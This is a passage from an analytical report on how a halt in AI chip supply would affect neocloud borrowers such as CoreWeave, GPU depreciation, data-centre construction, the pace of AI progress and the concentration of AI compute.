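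In a stall, a borrower can go bankrupt even as the chips it already has rise in value. If its loan is paid out in stages as chips arrive, it owes nothing for the chips that haven't come, but it still has to pay for the buildings meant for them and repay its other debts. CoreWeave's data-centre leases run for 12 to 15 years, while its long customer contracts last four or five. In September 2026 it had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power and was using about 1.7. Its interest bill that quarter was $846 million, more than twice its adjusted operating income.

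Stopping purchases would save CoreWeave a lot of cash, but not enough by itself to cover its debt repayments. It spent $9.4 billion on equipment in the quarter, while its operations generated just under $2 billion in net cash. Customers had paid $2.1 billion in advance, and without that money its operations would have used slightly more cash than they produced. It had about $11 billion of debt to repay in 2027. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion more in advances and deposits over the following three months, but only a little over $3 billion of that was for equipment already running.

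Late chips can also stop the parent company from receiving money that its running chips earn. Under four of the loans, a serious breach of the customer's contract lets lenders keep all the cash from that deal. CoreWeave has also guaranteed most of its chip loans, so trouble in one deal can lead to a claim on the whole company. Cape Fear Advisors found no sign that any of this had happened, and CoreWeave said it was meeting its loan conditions.

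Some leases put the risk on the customer instead. SpaceX rents GPUs from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo, and reportedly has to keep paying even if the chips fail. That makes the lender safer, but in a long halt SpaceX would pay for broken chips that it couldn't replace.

CoreWeave's August loan carries the opposite risk. It runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). CoreWeave will have to find new tenants before it repays the loan. A halt would make that easy and profitable, but a glut could leave rents too low to cover the payments.

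### How long a chip lasts in the accounts

Depreciation spreads a chip's cost over the years its owner expects to use it. CoreWeave has assumed six years. In January 2025, Meta moved to five and a half years, and Amazon cut the figure for some of its servers from six to five. For the invented site's $10 billion of chips, a six-year life means a yearly charge of $1.67 billion, and a four-year life means $2.5 billion. The choice changes reported profit by $0.83 billion a year but doesn't change how much cash comes in.

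Critics think six years is too long. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, notes that owners lengthened their estimates while a measure of H100 rents fell about 57 per cent between late 2023 and October 2025. He argues that chips lose value faster than borrowers repay the loans on them, and that after a default most of the recoverable value would be in sites with working power connections. A halt would reverse this, because many owners would have powered buildings and few would have chips, so a used GPU could be worth more than the space it stood in.

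The accounts wouldn't show that gain, because American rules let a company write down equipment that has lost value but not write it up when the market price rises. This matters for borrowing because two of CoreWeave's older loans can set repayments by comparing the debt with the chips' depreciated cost. That cost keeps falling on schedule during a shortage, even if the chips would sell for twice as much. A borrower could use the gain only by selling some chips or persuading a lender to refinance them.

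Carpinelli and colleagues worry that replacing chips so often leaves little cash for investors. If chip supply halted, owners couldn't buy replacements, so their cash flow would improve for a few years while their chips wore out.

### Which construction would stop first?

Builders would first pause the sites where they had spent little. If a company expects no chips for two years and pays 8 per cent interest, pausing saves about 17 per cent of its remaining spending. For a $10 billion building, that is $1.5 billion if $9 billion is left to spend, but only $0.17 billion if $1 billion is left. If stopping and restarting costs $0.5 billion in contractors' fees and lost places in queues, pausing is cheaper when more than about $3 billion is left to spend, and finishing the building is cheaper when less is left.

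Whether a builder stops work depends as much on its customers as on cost. A builder with a signed tenant may owe damages if it stops, while one without a tenant doesn't face that risk. Sites without a grid connection are also easy to abandon, because they would have been late anyway. CoreWeave has the right to leave some of its landlords' sites, so part of the loss would fall on companies that own only land and buildings.

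Orders for equipment would fall much faster than revenue. After its 2025 delay, CoreWeave cut its spending plan for the year from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, but lowered its revenue forecast by only about 3 per cent. Much of the spending moved into 2026. In a long halt, makers of cooling equipment and transformers couldn't count on getting postponed orders back.

Demand for electricity would grow more slowly too. If a third of the 43 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that SemiAnalysis expects builders to add in 2027 had no chips, utilities would sell about 14 gigawatts less than they had planned. Some would have built lines and power stations that other customers then had to pay for. Gas turbines would become easier to buy as data-centre builders gave up their places in the queue.

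These cancellations could cause the next shortage. If TSMC stopped starting wafers in March 2027 and resumed in March 2029, new servers would arrive from November 2029. The first would go into buildings the halt had left empty. But a new site begun in March 2029 that took 30 months to build wouldn't be finished until September 2031. Once the empty buildings filled up, there could again be too little power for new chips.

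### How much of AI progress comes from compute?

The AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of very rapid AI progress, attributed about half of past progress to more compute and half to better algorithms. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* uses that estimate to simulate the loss of Taiwan's factories.

Epoch AI puts growth in training compute at four- to fivefold a year, and Scher and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress amounts to a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. Together, these figures give a similar answer. A lab with four times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient can do what would previously have taken 12 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, which suits growth that multiplies, compute accounts for 56 per cent of that gain, or 59 per cent if compute grows fivefold.

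The split is useful for rough forecasts, though the two halves aren't independent, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and some improvements appear only in large models. The next table shows the time needed for progress that would take four years if compute kept tripling each year. The 1.7-fold case is Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of growth once AI has taken all the wafers it can from other products.

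| Yearly growth in compute | Algorithms improve as before | Half of algorithmic progress also depends on growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.7-fold | 5.4 years | 6.5 years |
| None | 8 years | 16 years |

A forecaster who expects a particular AI ability in 2030 should therefore add one and a half to two and a half years if growth slows, and at least four years if it comes to a lasting halt. The delay wouldn't begin at once, because chips already in production would keep arriving for months and a lab could move chips from other work to its largest run. Increasing that run from 100,000 chips to 400,000 would be enough for another year of fourfold growth.

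Compute also matters after training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that recent models have improved partly by using more computing power while they answer. In a shortage, difficult requests would compete for chips with other users' easier ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate sharply, and they give AI's help with AI research as a possible cause of acceleration.

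### Slower research or more efficient research?

One view is that a shortage would push researchers to get more from each chip. A lab that can't buy a tenfold larger cluster has more reason to look for a tenfold improvement in its software. Scarce compute could also make labs more selective about experiments. If a lab runs 100 experiments a month and learns little from 60 of them, it could respond to losing half its research chips by dropping mainly those 60.

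The opposing view is that finding more efficient methods itself takes a lot of compute. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a lab can't find out without running a large test. DeepSeek's experience fits both views, because it built cheap and efficient models with limited access to chips, but the chip shortage also delayed one of them.

The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict the results of large ones, and Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on the same question. If small experiments are reliable, a stall would mostly change what researchers work on. Otherwise, progress in algorithms would slow within a year or two, as labs used up the ideas they had already tested at scale.

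A chip shortage would not reduce the number of human researchers, but AI agents that do research need chips for their own work as well as for their experiments. The forum post's second simulation reflects this by having research effort grow in proportion to compute. A lab that had automated half its research would then be more exposed to a halt in chip supply than one that relied on people, even if it had been progressing faster before.

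### Would fewer companies control AI?

Today a newcomer can become a large owner quickly, because most chips are new. A company that bought a tenth of the computing power sold in 2025 would have gone from nothing to 6.5 per cent of the world's total in 12 months. If chip supply halted, a newcomer could grow only by buying or renting from existing owners, mainly the few large companies that hold most AI compute.

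Weak borrowers would probably sell to strong ones. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, and he predicted that many of the 200 or more neoclouds would fail or merge. Feeley, who quotes him, expects companies with strong credit to buy those neoclouds' assets at a discount. However, Musk's SpaceX competes with neoclouds, and demand for CoreWeave's December loan shows that money was still available where Meta was paying the rent. Smaller companies had fewer choices. Nebius took a 364-day bridge loan from Citi while it waited for the bond market to improve, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026).

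Chips are less likely to sell at a discount. In a halt, a neocloud that owned 10,000 working GPUs and had no long contracts could ask a high price for them or refuse to sell. Empty buildings would sell at a discount, but they would give their buyers an advantage only after chip deliveries resumed.

Better algorithms could also make models as good as today's best cheap enough for many more companies to train. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a lab with a ninth of the leader's chips could match the leader's present model in two years. But the leader would have a better model by then and still have nine times as many chips, so the best models could stay with a few companies.

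A stall's effect on the balance between countries would depend on which of them lost supply. In the forum post's second simulation, Taiwan's factories are lost in November 2026, and a Chinese lab draws level with its American rival by the end of 2028. The simulation assumes that the Chinese lab steals its rival's best model and that its computing power keeps growing at the old rate after the loss. That growth is hard to believe, because China has few advanced chip factories of its own. If both countries were cut off, the United States would start with many more installed chips, and its lead would shrink mainly as those chips wore out.
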